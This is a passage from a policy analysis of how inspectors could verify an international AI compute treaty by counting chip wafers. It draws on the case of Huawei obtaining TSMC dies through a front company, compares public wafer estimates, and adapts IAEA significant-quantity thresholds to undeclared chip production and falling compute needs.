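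Later shipments provide another check. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues put Huawei's output at 507,000 Ascends in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs. Allowing for packaging losses, these would have required at least 2.1 million good dies. If only 70% of the 2.9 million dies were good, Huawei would have used them all by the end of 2025. But Patel and colleagues expected the stock to run out within nine months, which could mean as late as June 2026, and SMIC had also supplied some dies. This is only weak evidence that all 2.9 million dies were good, because their model presumably started from that assumption.

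### What the case shows about hiding production

Even on the lowest estimate, Huawei got enough dies from TSMC for more than two reference clusters, although TSMC had strong commercial reasons to obey US law. The orders were easy to overlook at TSMC's scale. They averaged between 1,100 and 2,400 wafers a month over the 22 months from January 2023 to October 2024. The $500 million that Huawei reportedly paid equals 1.2% of what TSMC earned from 3 nm and 5 nm wafers in 2024 alone.

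TSMC recorded and sold all these wafers, so an inspector who compared its output with its records would have found no discrepancy. Only the stated customer and purpose were false. To catch this kind of deception, an inspector has to check what is on the wafers as well as how many there are.

The discovery depended on Huawei putting the chips into products that outsiders could buy and open. TechInsights could not buy and open accelerators that a state kept in its own secret data centre. The state might also have a willing fab, so it would not need a front company. A government might therefore be able to hide such production for much longer than Huawei's 22 months.

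Outside analysts had noticed the route but underestimated its size. In autumn 2024, SemiAnalysis wrote that Huawei had obtained "thousands" of advanced TSMC wafers through Sophgo and other Chinese design firms, and called this a low volume compared with SMIC's production of the 910B. About six months later, SemiAnalysis' die count implied that Huawei had obtained at least 36,000. SemiAnalysis also reported that every 910B and 910C that TechInsights, the US government and others had examined contained TSMC dies.

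The case is much weaker evidence about a secret fab. TSMC already had the machines, the staff and a mature 7 nm process, so Huawei needed only a design, money and a company willing to lend its name. A state building a covert fab would have to supply the machines, staff and process itself, and hide the construction. Huawei went through TSMC while SMIC, hampered by export controls, was struggling to start producing Ascend dies, according to Patel and colleagues. This suggests that producing the dies was the hard part.

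### Outside estimates are too coarse to find a missing cluster

If one of the world's most closely watched companies could hide this much production, public estimates of wafer output might be a useful second check. Epoch AI and SemiAnalysis have both estimated how many 3 nm wafers TSMC shipped in 2025.

| Quarter of 2025 | Epoch AI | SemiAnalysis | Difference | Difference ÷ 3,900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
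| First | 244,000 | 215,000 | 29,000 | 7.4 |
| Second | 302,000 | 285,000 | 17,000 | 4.4 |
| Third | 332,000 | 300,000 | 32,000 | 8.2 |
| Fourth | 400,000 | 385,000 | 15,000 | 3.8 |

The estimates agree well for most purposes, since Epoch AI's are only 4% to 13% higher. But each difference is several times the 3,900 wafers in the reference case. It is an even larger multiple of the 870 to 1,830 wafers that the reference run needs if the violator makes Rubins, which do use a 3 nm process.

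Epoch AI divides TSMC's revenue from each process by an estimated price per wafer, so an error in the price carries over to the wafer count. A 1% error changes the fourth-quarter result by about 4,000 wafers. Epoch AI's price range for a 3 nm wafer, $17,000 to $22,000, gives between 364,000 and 471,000 wafers for that quarter. Epoch AI suspects that it disagrees with SemiAnalysis partly because it uses one fixed price, while the true average changes with TSMC's mix of customers and products.

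Better price data would not solve this, because even a perfect revenue-based estimate would miss wafers that a fab leaves out of its accounts. Sophgo's wafers did bring in revenue, but an outside estimate would have included them in TSMC's total without any sign that they were unusual.

Packaging estimates have similar gaps. Epoch AI and JP Morgan give close estimates of AMD's CoWoS use in 2025, at 55,000 and 52,000 wafers. For Google's chips that year, Epoch AI estimates 81,000 wafers, while JP Morgan gives 96,000 for Broadcom, which helps Google make them. The 2024 figures were 51,000 and 70,000. Some of the gap may be chips that Broadcom makes for other customers, such as Meta, but JP Morgan doesn't publish its method. In both years, the gap between the Google and Broadcom figures is more than twice the 6,700 packaging wafers in the reference case.

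Public data can reveal larger shipments. For example, a jump in unexplained HBM sales matched reports of Samsung supplying 7 million stacks to China. Epoch AI calculates that those stacks would have cost $1.3 billion to $1.7 billion, over half of the unexplained $2.65 billion. But the shipment was about eight times what the reference cluster needs, and Epoch AI already knew of the reports when it interpreted the jump. It also warns that its quarterly figures depend heavily on assumptions about timing.

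### What a fab's own records could add

An inspector with access to the fab could count wafers instead of inferring them from revenue. The most direct evidence would be lot records, which follow each box of 25 wafers through production. The reference cluster's 3,900 wafers fill 156 boxes, and every wafer in them should end up shipped, stored or scrapped. The obvious way to hide wafers is to record them as scrap. If TSMC's 5 nm lines scrapped 3% of their wafers, that would be about 17,000 a quarter, enough for four reference clusters. An inspector would therefore want to see the scrapped wafers, or at least their test results.

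A dishonest fab could delete whole lots from its records, so the inspector should compare them with the logs of individual machines. At about 80 mask layers, 3,900 wafers pass through lithography machines more than 300,000 times. To hide those wafers, the fab would have to remove the exposures from the logs, along with the matching etching and cleaning steps on other machines. The logs can't give an exact wafer count, because fabs also run test wafers and repeat failed exposures, but the fab would have to explain a persistent excess of exposures over the number its recorded lots require.

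Material purchases are less precise but harder for the fab to falsify alone, because its suppliers keep records too. Every wafer start uses a blank wafer, and every exposure uses light-sensitive chemicals. Many of China's suppliers are abroad, and Patel and colleagues report that SMIC and CXMT still import large volumes of chemicals and materials that only one company makes. This check would work best on small fabs. At a fab that starts 5,000 wafers a month, 3,900 extra blanks would stand out, but at TSMC they would be 0.7% of one quarter's 5 nm production and could be explained as test wafers.

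None of these counts would have exposed Sophgo, whose lots, exposures and purchases were all genuine. To catch a case like that, inspectors need to know who ordered a chip and what it is. US rules already provide for some of the paperwork, including the quarterly reports that chipmakers submit and the forms used to vet chip designers, both of which Warren's letter requests. But a front company can lie on a form, so inspectors would also have to examine the chips.

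Inspectors could pick lots at random and compare a die from each with the declared design, much as TechInsights did with a finished chip. TSMC's 5 nm lines finish about 23,000 lots a quarter. If 156 of those were AI chips labelled as phone processors, inspectors would have to sample about 340 lots, a manageable number, for a 90% chance of catching at least one. A larger diversion would require fewer samples. Sampling works only if the lots the fab shows inspectors include the mislabelled ones, so the counts of lots and exposures are still necessary.

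### Forecasts of Huawei's output

Huawei's production provides a third check, because analysts have forecast it and then revised their numbers. Forecasts for 2025 differed by a factor of four. One report gave 200,000 Ascends, and TechNode reported a forecast of 700,000. Patel and colleagues rejected the 200,000 figure as far too low and forecast 805,000. Epoch AI later estimated 800,000, but it may have relied on some of the same evidence as Patel and colleagues, and Huawei hasn't confirmed either number.

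The low figure might have been a reasonable estimate of SMIC's dies alone, leaving out the millions from TSMC. Patel and colleagues thought that SMIC gave Ascends only a small share of its advanced capacity, because phone processors were better business. At a 30% yield, 200,000 910Cs would need about 1,500 SMIC wafers a month, which would fit that account.

The forecasts for 2026 went wrong for a different reason. Patel and colleagues predicted in September 2025 that Huawei would have enough Chinese HBM for only 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. Epoch AI's median estimate for the year is 1.5 million Ascends, and the Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei expected to ship that many. There is no final count yet. The next table compares the two estimates by memory source.

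| Memory | Patel and colleagues | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese HBM | 250,000 to 300,000 | 240,000 |
| Remaining foreign stockpile and HBM smuggled in 2025 | – | 430,000 |
| Other smuggled HBM | – | 80,000 |
| Memory other than HBM | – | 750,000 |
| Total | 250,000 to 300,000 | 1,500,000 |

The estimates for Chinese HBM are close, so they don't explain the error. More than half of the difference comes from the Ascend 950PR, which probably uses memory similar to LPDDR. Patel and colleagues had dismissed such memory, but it was good enough for a chip designed to process prompts. Counting all 750,000 of these chips overstates their importance for training.

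Much of the rest comes from foreign HBM that Patel and colleagues expected to run out by the end of 2025, though their own numbers gave them reason to doubt this. A 910B has four stacks and a 910C has eight, so the Ascends they counted for 2024 and 2025 would have used roughly 8 to 9 million of the 13 million stacks China had obtained. Other companies' chips may have used some of the remainder, but 4 million stacks would be enough for about half a million more 910Cs. Epoch AI's estimate of 430,000 is consistent with that.

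IFP made a better estimate by counting Huawei's stockpile of components. In spring 2025, it estimated that Huawei had enough for around one million 910Cs. Patel and colleagues' figure of 653,000 for 2025 and the 430,000 that Epoch AI expects in 2026 add up to 1.08 million.

By Epoch AI's conversion, the 1.5 million Ascends equal 880,000 H100s on paper. At the practical values used earlier (0.6 H100s per 910C and 0.4 per 950), they would equal about 690,000 H100s, or four reference clusters. A verifier who had relied on the September 2025 forecast would have expected the equivalent of at most 180,000 H100s, barely more than one cluster.

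The wafer formula reveals a mistake about SMIC's capacity, although that capacity doesn't explain the forecasting errors. Patel and colleagues wrote that 20,000 SMIC wafers a month would be enough to make "millions of Ascend die per month". That many wafers can hold at most 1.6 million dies of the 910C's size, of which about 480,000 would work at a 30% yield. They may have meant millions a year. Making the 5 million 910Cs they thought possible in 2026 with unlimited HBM would require a yield of about 55% at 20,000 wafers a month, well above the published estimates.

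Huawei's output can't establish SMIC's yield, because memory supply limited production. It is also uncertain how many of the Ascends made in 2025 had SMIC dies. In December 2025, the chairman of the US House Select Committee on China wrote that the available evidence suggested Huawei's flagship chip came from Taiwan and South Korea (*Moolenaar*, 2025).

The 950 should depend much more on SMIC, but an outsider still couldn't work out the yield from sales alone. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 includes 1.07 million of these chips, with two dies each. If SMIC started 20,000 wafers a month and used them all for the 950, a yield of only 7% would be enough. At the 46% assumed earlier, SMIC would need about 2,900 wafers a month. To work out the yield, an outsider would also have to know how many wafers SMIC set aside for Huawei.

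## Set the level of undeclared production that would threaten a treaty

A fab's wafer accounts will rarely balance, even if everyone is honest, because machines break some wafers and engineers forget to log others they use for tests. Inspectors therefore have to decide in advance how many missing wafers would be dangerous. Nuclear inspectors faced the same problem with uranium and plutonium, and their solution is a useful model.

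### How nuclear inspectors set their level

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear plants to check that states aren't diverting material to weapons. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005) describes how the agency quantified this aim. Its standard agreement called for "timely detection" of the loss of "significant quantities" of nuclear material, but defined neither phrase. An advisory group of experts proposed values in 1977, and the agency accepted them as provisional guidelines.

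A significant quantity is roughly the amount of material from which a state might be able to make one bomb. The IAEA sets it at 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. These amounts allow for material lost during manufacturing, just as the wafer counts allow for faulty dies.

The agency also estimates how long a state would take to turn each material into bomb components, assuming it had already built and tested everything else. Plutonium metal would take 7 to 10 days, plutonium in used reactor fuel 1 to 3 months, and low-enriched uranium 3 to 12 months. The matching goals in the 2001 edition of the IAEA glossary called for inspectors to detect a loss within one month for material ready for weapons use, three months for used fuel and a year for low-enriched uranium.

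No inspection is certain to catch a loss, so the 2001 edition also gave target probabilities. Inspectors aimed for a 90% chance of detection in their stricter checks and 20% in the looser ones, and usually kept the chance of a false alarm at 5% or less.

Critics say the quantities are too high and the times too long. Cochran's organisation, the Natural Resources Defense Council, argued that the values for plutonium and highly enriched uranium were about eight times too high. It estimated that a technically advanced state could make a small bomb from 1 kg of plutonium, and a less capable one from 3 kg. Cochran also points out that the one-month goal is longer than the 7 to 10 days a state would need, and that even a month is too short for diplomatic pressure to work. According to Baker, critics also say that enrichment technology has become much faster since the agency set its inspection intervals.

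An AI treaty would have the same problems. The amount of compute a state needs depends on its skill and falls as technology improves. Governments also need time to act after inspectors discover a loss.

### A significant quantity of chips

By analogy, a significant quantity of chips is the number enough for one prohibited training run. Inspectors would have to notice that these chips were missing before the run could finish.

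The next table shows how much time they would have, depending on what the state has hidden. It follows the IAEA in assuming that the state has prepared everything else, including the data centre, the power supply, the memory and the software. The last row uses the earlier example of a new fab that can make 2,000 wafers a month.

| What the state has hidden | What it still has to do | Time until a 90-day run ends |
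|---|---|---|
| Finished accelerators | Train the model | 3 months |
| Finished logic wafers | Package the chips, then train | 5.3 months |
| Blank wafers at a working fab | Make and package the chips, then train | 8.5 months |
| A site for a new fab | Build the fab, then do all of the above | About 4 years |

Suppose governments need two months to confirm a report and agree on a response. Inspectors would then have one month to notice missing accelerators, but more than six months to notice that a fab had started undeclared wafers. They should therefore check warehouses and data centres much more often than they audit a fab's wafer records.

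Chips differ from plutonium in two ways that affect this threshold. A cluster can start another training run as soon as it finishes one, whereas a bomb uses up its plutonium. A state can also use fewer chips if it trains for longer, but taking longer doesn't reduce the plutonium a bomb needs.

A training run needs a certain amount of chip-time, about 350 million H100-hours for the reference run. A state can supply this with many chips or with fewer chips running for longer. Scher and Thiergart suggest a similar measure for declared data centres, where operators would show that too few unverified chip-hours remained for a violation. A verifier has to choose the length of the run to convert chip-hours into a number of wafers.

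### The proposed limits in wafers

This table converts the proposed limits into wafers, using the reference case's 42 working H100s per wafer. For the FLOP limits, the conversion assumes a 90-day run at 40% utilisation. The FLOP/s limits refer to peak speed. The last column gives the number of 25-wafer boxes, the size fabs use, that the wafers would fill.

| Limit | H100s | Logic wafers | Boxes |
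|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100-equivalents | 16 | 0.4 | Less than 1 |
| 1e24 FLOP | 325 | 8 | Less than 1 |
| 1e25 FLOP | 3,250 | 77 | 3 |
| 1e19 FLOP/s | 10,100 | 240 | 10 |
| 1e20 FLOP/s | 101,000 | 2,400 | 96 |
| 5e26 FLOP (reference) | 162,500 | 3,900 | 156 |
| 1e27 FLOP | 325,000 | 7,700 | 308 |

A single box supplies about 1,050 H100s, which could perform 1.3e25 FLOP in a year. A fab that lost track of one box would therefore have lost enough silicon to violate either the 1e24 or the 1e25 FLOP ban.

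By contrast, inspectors can't realistically enforce the limit of 16 H100-equivalents at a fab, where one mishandled wafer could mean the loss of 16 good dies. The limit makes sense only as a rule about which data centres to monitor, which is how Scher and colleagues use it.

Even the 1e24 FLOP threshold for a ban may be too low for the verification methods that researchers have studied most. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) concentrate on violations that use thousands of high-end chips for several months. They warn that methods relying on random samples and approximation may be unable to tell smaller violations from statistical noise. A run of 1e25 FLOP would use 3,250 H100s, which is within their scope, but a run of 1e24 FLOP would use only 325.

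A state could also combine chips from a secret fab, under-reporting at a declared fab and a warehouse, keeping each amount too small to set off an alarm. Baker and colleagues suggest a safety margin for this kind of problem, such as halving the threshold for each of two routes. With three routes, a verifier could divide the threshold by three, which would set the alarm level for each at 1,300 wafers in the reference case.

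### Longer runs and slow accumulation

The IAEA distinguishes abrupt diversion, in which a state takes a significant quantity at once, from protracted diversion, in which it takes small amounts that add up. Protracted diversion is a greater danger with chips because the violator can collect them slowly and then train slowly.

The next table shows how many H100 wafers a state would have to hide each month.

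| Training compute (FLOP) | Wafers over 3 months, 90-day run | Wafers over 3 years, 90-day run | Wafers over 3 years, one-year run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1e24 | 2.6 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| 1e25 | 26 | 2.1 | 0.5 |
| 5e26 (reference) | 1,290 | 107 | 26 |
| 1e27 | 2,570 | 214 | 53 |

For the reference run, a state willing to wait would need to make only 26 wafers a month in secret, about one box of wafers, instead of 1,290. TSMC's 5 nm lines make more than 7,000 times as many. If the state trained on the chips as they arrived, 18 wafers a month would be enough to finish the run in three years, not counting the initial months of fabrication and packaging.

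The state would have to keep such a slow project secret for about four years, and its model would probably be out of date by the end unless the treaty had stopped everyone else. But an inspector who looked only for sudden losses would miss the project.

Annual accounting could also miss undeclared production spread over several years. The IAEA's definition of protracted diversion covers small amounts that add up to a significant quantity within one accounting period. If AI inspectors restarted their count every year and ignored any loss below 3,900 wafers, a state could hide 1,300 a year and have enough for the reference cluster after three years. Inspectors should therefore keep a running total of unexplained wafers across years.

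Inspectors could eventually remove old wafers from the total, since chips wear out and fall behind newer ones. But a treaty that slowed chip development would keep hidden chips competitive for longer, so inspectors would have to keep old wafers in the total for longer.

### A rule based on one prohibited run

The most direct rule is to raise the alarm when the running total of unexplained wafers would be enough for one prohibited run. The 2001 IAEA glossary similarly classifies a discrepancy of one significant quantity or more as a possible anomaly. The advantage of alarming at this level is that it follows from the harm the treaty is meant to prevent, so anyone can recalculate it if negotiators change the limit.

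The main weakness is that the violator controls several of the inputs. If inspectors assume a 90-day run, a state can plan a two-year run on 20,000 H100s, which take only about 480 wafers to make. It can also design a more efficient chip or improve its utilisation. A well-informed violator could therefore stay far below an alarm level of 3,900 wafers.

Inspectors can reduce this problem by planning for the longest run they think a state could keep secret. In the reference case, a one-year run would put the level at about 950 wafers. Inspectors can also respond to amounts below the level. Baker and colleagues recommend responding to ambiguous evidence in steps, starting with a request for clarification and moving through a focused investigation and more intrusive checks to a temporary shutdown of computing clusters. If 100 missing wafers lead to questions and 950 lead to a full investigation,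 an error in the level does less harm.

However, a low alarm level can lead to frequent false alarms. Suppose inspectors ran one statistical test a month at each of ten fabs, and each test had the 5% chance of a false alarm that the IAEA allowed. They would expect six false alarms a year even if nobody cheated. Governments might start to ignore the alarms, or use them as an excuse to accuse each other.

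Plutonium is harder to account for than wafers. According to Cochran, plants that extract plutonium from used fuel typically have accounting errors of 0.5% to 1% of the plutonium they process. At a large plant, a state could take a significant quantity within this margin in about a month. Wafers are separate objects, so inspectors with access to the fab can count them exactly, including the scrapped ones.

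The rule also has to account for chips that were missing before the treaty began. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that around a million AI chips worldwide may be unaccounted for, after excluding those that investigators could probably trace. If these were all as fast as H100s, they would fill six reference clusters. A state with a tenth of them would need only about 1,500 more wafers to finish the reference run in 90 days, and none to finish it in a year. The suspected hidden stock could be subtracted from the alarm level, but any estimate of that stock will be very rough.

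### A rule based on a share of the world's compute

Another option is to raise the alarm when hidden chips reach a fixed share of the world's declared compute. The reasoning is that a secret project with 1% of the world's chips can't easily overtake everyone else. The rule needs no estimate of how much compute is dangerous, so it would suit a treaty with no FLOP limit.

We can test the rule using Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of 20.2 million frontier AI chips for the world's stock. If we treat every chip as an H100, 1% of the stock is 202,000 chips, or about 4,800 wafers. That many H100s could do a run of 6.2e26 FLOP in 90 days, which is larger than the reference run. The threshold would have to be 0.2% to catch the reference run if it were spread over a year, and 0.0016% to catch a 90-day run at the 1e24 FLOP limit.

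The strongest argument against the rule is that it compares the violator's chips with the declared stock. If the treaty bans large training runs, the owners of declared chips can't use them for such runs, so a secret cluster with 1% of the world's chips could be the only one training a frontier model. The alarm level would also rise whenever the declared stock grew, even as better algorithms reduced the compute needed to train a dangerous model.

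One answer is to use the rule only in a treaty that slows development without stopping it. If declared developers can keep training with most of the world's chips, a small secret project is much less likely to get ahead of them. Negotiators could also base the share on the stock on the day the treaty begins, so that the alarm level wouldn't rise. But that would give them a fixed number of chips, which they might as well derive from the training runs they want to prevent.

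### A rule against any undeclared advanced fab

The simplest rule treats any undeclared advanced fab as a violation, whatever it makes, because the fab could make enough chips for a violation before inspectors worked out its yield. At the reference yields, a fab starting 5,000 wafers a month would start enough wafers to reach any limit in the table above within seven weeks, although the finished chips would take another five and a half months. A fab starting 1,000 wafers a month would start enough to pass the 1e25 limit in less than three days.

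Nuclear inspectors treat secret facilities in much the same way. Baker notes that states generally have no peaceful reason to hide a nuclear facility, so finding one strongly suggests a weapons programme. The inference is weaker for fabs, because a state might hide one to make ordinary military electronics. A treaty could address this by requiring states to declare every advanced fab, including military ones, which inspectors could examine under special secrecy rules.

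Sceptics could reply that this rule addresses a problem that hardly exists. Even a tiny fab making only eight wafers needs most of the machines and expertise of a large one, which is partly why Koopmanschap and Barten consider covert frontier fabs infeasible today.

That is a good argument against panicking over small wafer counts, but it doesn't undermine the rule. If secret fabs are so hard to build, a ban on them would hardly burden honest states. The difficulty also gives inspectors more to look for. Baker suggests using satellites and other intelligence to watch for construction, monitoring the sales of companies that supply fabs, and inspecting suspicious sites at short notice.

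An AI inspectorate would probably find few secret fabs without tips from intelligence agencies. Baker finds that the IAEA has investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities in four states. In three of them, it acted mainly or entirely on such tips. The fourth was Iraq, where inspectors had exceptional powers after the Gulf War.

The treaty would also have to define "advanced" to suit its compute limit. Any reduction in the limit lowers the number of wafers needed to reach it, but a secret fab becomes much simpler only when the limit is low enough for an older process to supply the computing power. The 14 nm generation can do this at 1e24 FLOP, so a treaty with that limit would have to count 14 nm as advanced. With a limit of 1e27 FLOP, the treaty could probably concentrate on 7 nm and below.

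Koopmanschap and Barten argue that, as the limit falls, hidden data centres would become a problem before hidden fabs. At any given limit, a fab is larger and easier to detect than the data centre that would use its chips. Fabs still matter, because inspectors who miss the data centre may find the fab that supplied it.

### The three rules in practice

The next table applies the rules to three cases. The first two columns of results show how long the state could continue hidden production before it reached each of two alarm levels, assuming inspectors knew about all of it. The levels are 40,100 H100-equivalents for a one-year version of the reference run and 202,000 H100-equivalents for 1% of the world's compute.

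| Case | One prohibited run | 1% of world compute | Any undeclared fab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei's dies from TSMC, lowest estimate | 2 months | 11 months | No alarm |
| One box a month missing from a declared 5 nm fab | 3 years | 16 years | No alarm |
| Secret fab making 100 wafers a month at a 10% yield | 5.5 years | 28 years | Alarm on discovery |

The ban on undeclared fabs would not cover the Huawei case, because TSMC made the dies in declared plants. Under the rule based on one prohibited run, inspectors would have caught it early if they had known what the wafers were for. But that rule would allow a small secret fab to operate for years, during which its engineers could improve the yield and expand production.

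A treaty should therefore use both rules. It could ban all undeclared advanced fabs and keep a running total of unexplained wafers at the declared ones. The 1% rule adds little because it is slower than the one-run rule in every case. With a limit of 1e24 FLOP, the one-run rule would also cover the secret fab, which would make enough chips for a violation in its first month.

### How the level falls as algorithms improve

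Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute by improving model design, training methods and data. A common estimate is that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls by about two-thirds each year. Some researchers think progress is much faster, but others dispute their estimates.

The next table shows how the reference case changes if a state wants a model as capable as one trained with 5e26 FLOP today. The main calculation assumes an improvement of three times a year. The last two columns illustrate improvements of 10 times a year, which represents the high estimates, and 1.5 times a year, which represents a world in which a treaty slows research.

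| Years from now | FLOP needed at 3x a year | H100s for 90 days at 3x | Wafers at 3x | Wafers at 10x | Wafers at 1.5x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5e26 | 162,500 | 3,900 | 3,900 | 3,900 |
| 1 | 1.7e26 | 54,200 | 1,300 | 390 | 2,600 |
| 2 | 5.6e25 | 18,100 | 430 | 39 | 1,700 |
| 3 | 1.9e25 | 6,000 | 140 | 4 | 1,100 |

If progress cuts the number of wafers needed for the cluster by a factor of three each year, they fit in six boxes after three years and in one after about four and a half. At a factor of 10 a year, they fit in one box after just over two years, and at 1.5, after more than 12. How long counting wafers remains useful therefore depends on the rate of progress, and disagreement about that rate matters much more than disagreement about yields.

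The cluster also becomes easier to hide. After about two and a half years at the middle rate, it would need only 10,000 H100s, the size at which satellite searches become unreliable. In a test cited by Koopmanschap and Barten, a program that looked for data centres in satellite images found every one above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. The sample is tiny, but Koopmanschap and Barten offer a plausible explanation, which is that smaller sites don't need the large cooling systems that make data centres look unusual. If a state actively tries to conceal its cluster, they think inspectors can't rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s even today.

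These calculations probably exaggerate the danger from a secret project run by a state that has never trained a large model. Companies keep many of their best methods secret, and such a state couldn't use all of them right away. The calculations may understate the danger from a state with a leading AI company, because the state could order the company to share what it knows. A verifier who can't tell which kind of project to expect should plan for the stronger one.

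A limit written in FLOP stays the same unless negotiators change it, so eight wafers will still be enough to break a 1e24 ban in three years. But by then, a legal run just below the limit will be as good as a run of 2.7e25 FLOP today, which is more than GPT-4 used. At the same rate of progress, it would match the reference run a little under six years from now. Negotiators who want to keep dangerous models out of reach will have to lower both the limit and the alarm level.

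### Better chips and limits on research

Better chip design also lowers the level, but more slowly. A wafer of Nvidia's V100s, from 2017, supplies 5.3 H100-equivalents, and a wafer of H100s, from 2022, supplies 42, an improvement of about 1.5 times a year. From the H100 to the 2026 Rubin, the rate was between 1.2 and 1.5 times a year, depending on how much faster Rubin trains in practice. If the state in the table could use Rubins, it would need 30 to 70 wafers after three years instead of 140.

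A secret producer would find it harder to benefit from better chips than from better algorithms, because an algorithm can be leaked in an email, while a 3 nm process requires new machines and years of work. The exception is a state that can divert wafers from a fab like TSMC's, since it would get better chips as the fab began making them for its customers. If a treaty stopped the development of new AI chips, even that state would have to keep using the old designs.

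Limits on research would slow the fall in the number of wafers needed. The research ban that Scher and colleagues propose would also cover work that makes the treaty harder to verify, and inspectors would check compliance through interviews and whistleblowers, among other methods. If such a ban slowed algorithmic progress from a factor of 3 a year to a factor of 1.5, the reference cluster would need 1,100 wafers after three years instead of 140. That would give inspectors about eight times as much margin, a larger gain than they could get from any likely improvement in counting wafers.

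It's hard to say whether a research ban could achieve this. A few people with a small cluster can test many ideas, and an algorithm, unlike a fab, leaves no physical trace. Scher and colleagues also warn that AI systems may soon automate AI research. Their treaty would let people keep using existing models, so inspectors would have to make sure nobody used them to look for better algorithms.

Baker and colleagues suggest a narrower ban on algorithmic experiments that use a lot of compute. Inspectors could check compliance by monitoring chips. They think the ban would gain time but have serious drawbacks, and they doubt any treaty can keep a given capability out of reach forever. In their view, verification should delay the newest capabilities long enough for governments to understand them and prepare defences.

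*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, deliberately makes the pessimistic assumptions that algorithms may improve rapidly and that developers can spread training over many small data centres with little loss of efficiency. A verifier who accepted both assumptions would use the 10x column and stop relying on satellite searches. If the assumptions turned out to be wrong, inspectors would spend years checking small sites that posed no danger.

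A compromise is to start with the middle rate and revise the level every year as inspectors and researchers learn more about algorithms. The IAEA's significant quantities were the same in 2022 as in 2001, and they remained meaningful because weapons designers still need plutonium. But if an AI treaty's alarm level were left unchanged, it would be thousands of times too high within eight years at the middle rate.

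Revising the level would be easier if few governments had to agree. Partly for this reason, Scher and colleagues would give the decision to a small executive council led by the United States and China. Negotiators could also write a yearly reduction into the treaty, so that the level would fall unless the council acted to stop it. Each reduction would make the treaty more expensive by bringing more companies and countries under inspection. Once the level fell below a single box, there would be little point in recalculating it, and inspectors would have to account for every advanced wafer.
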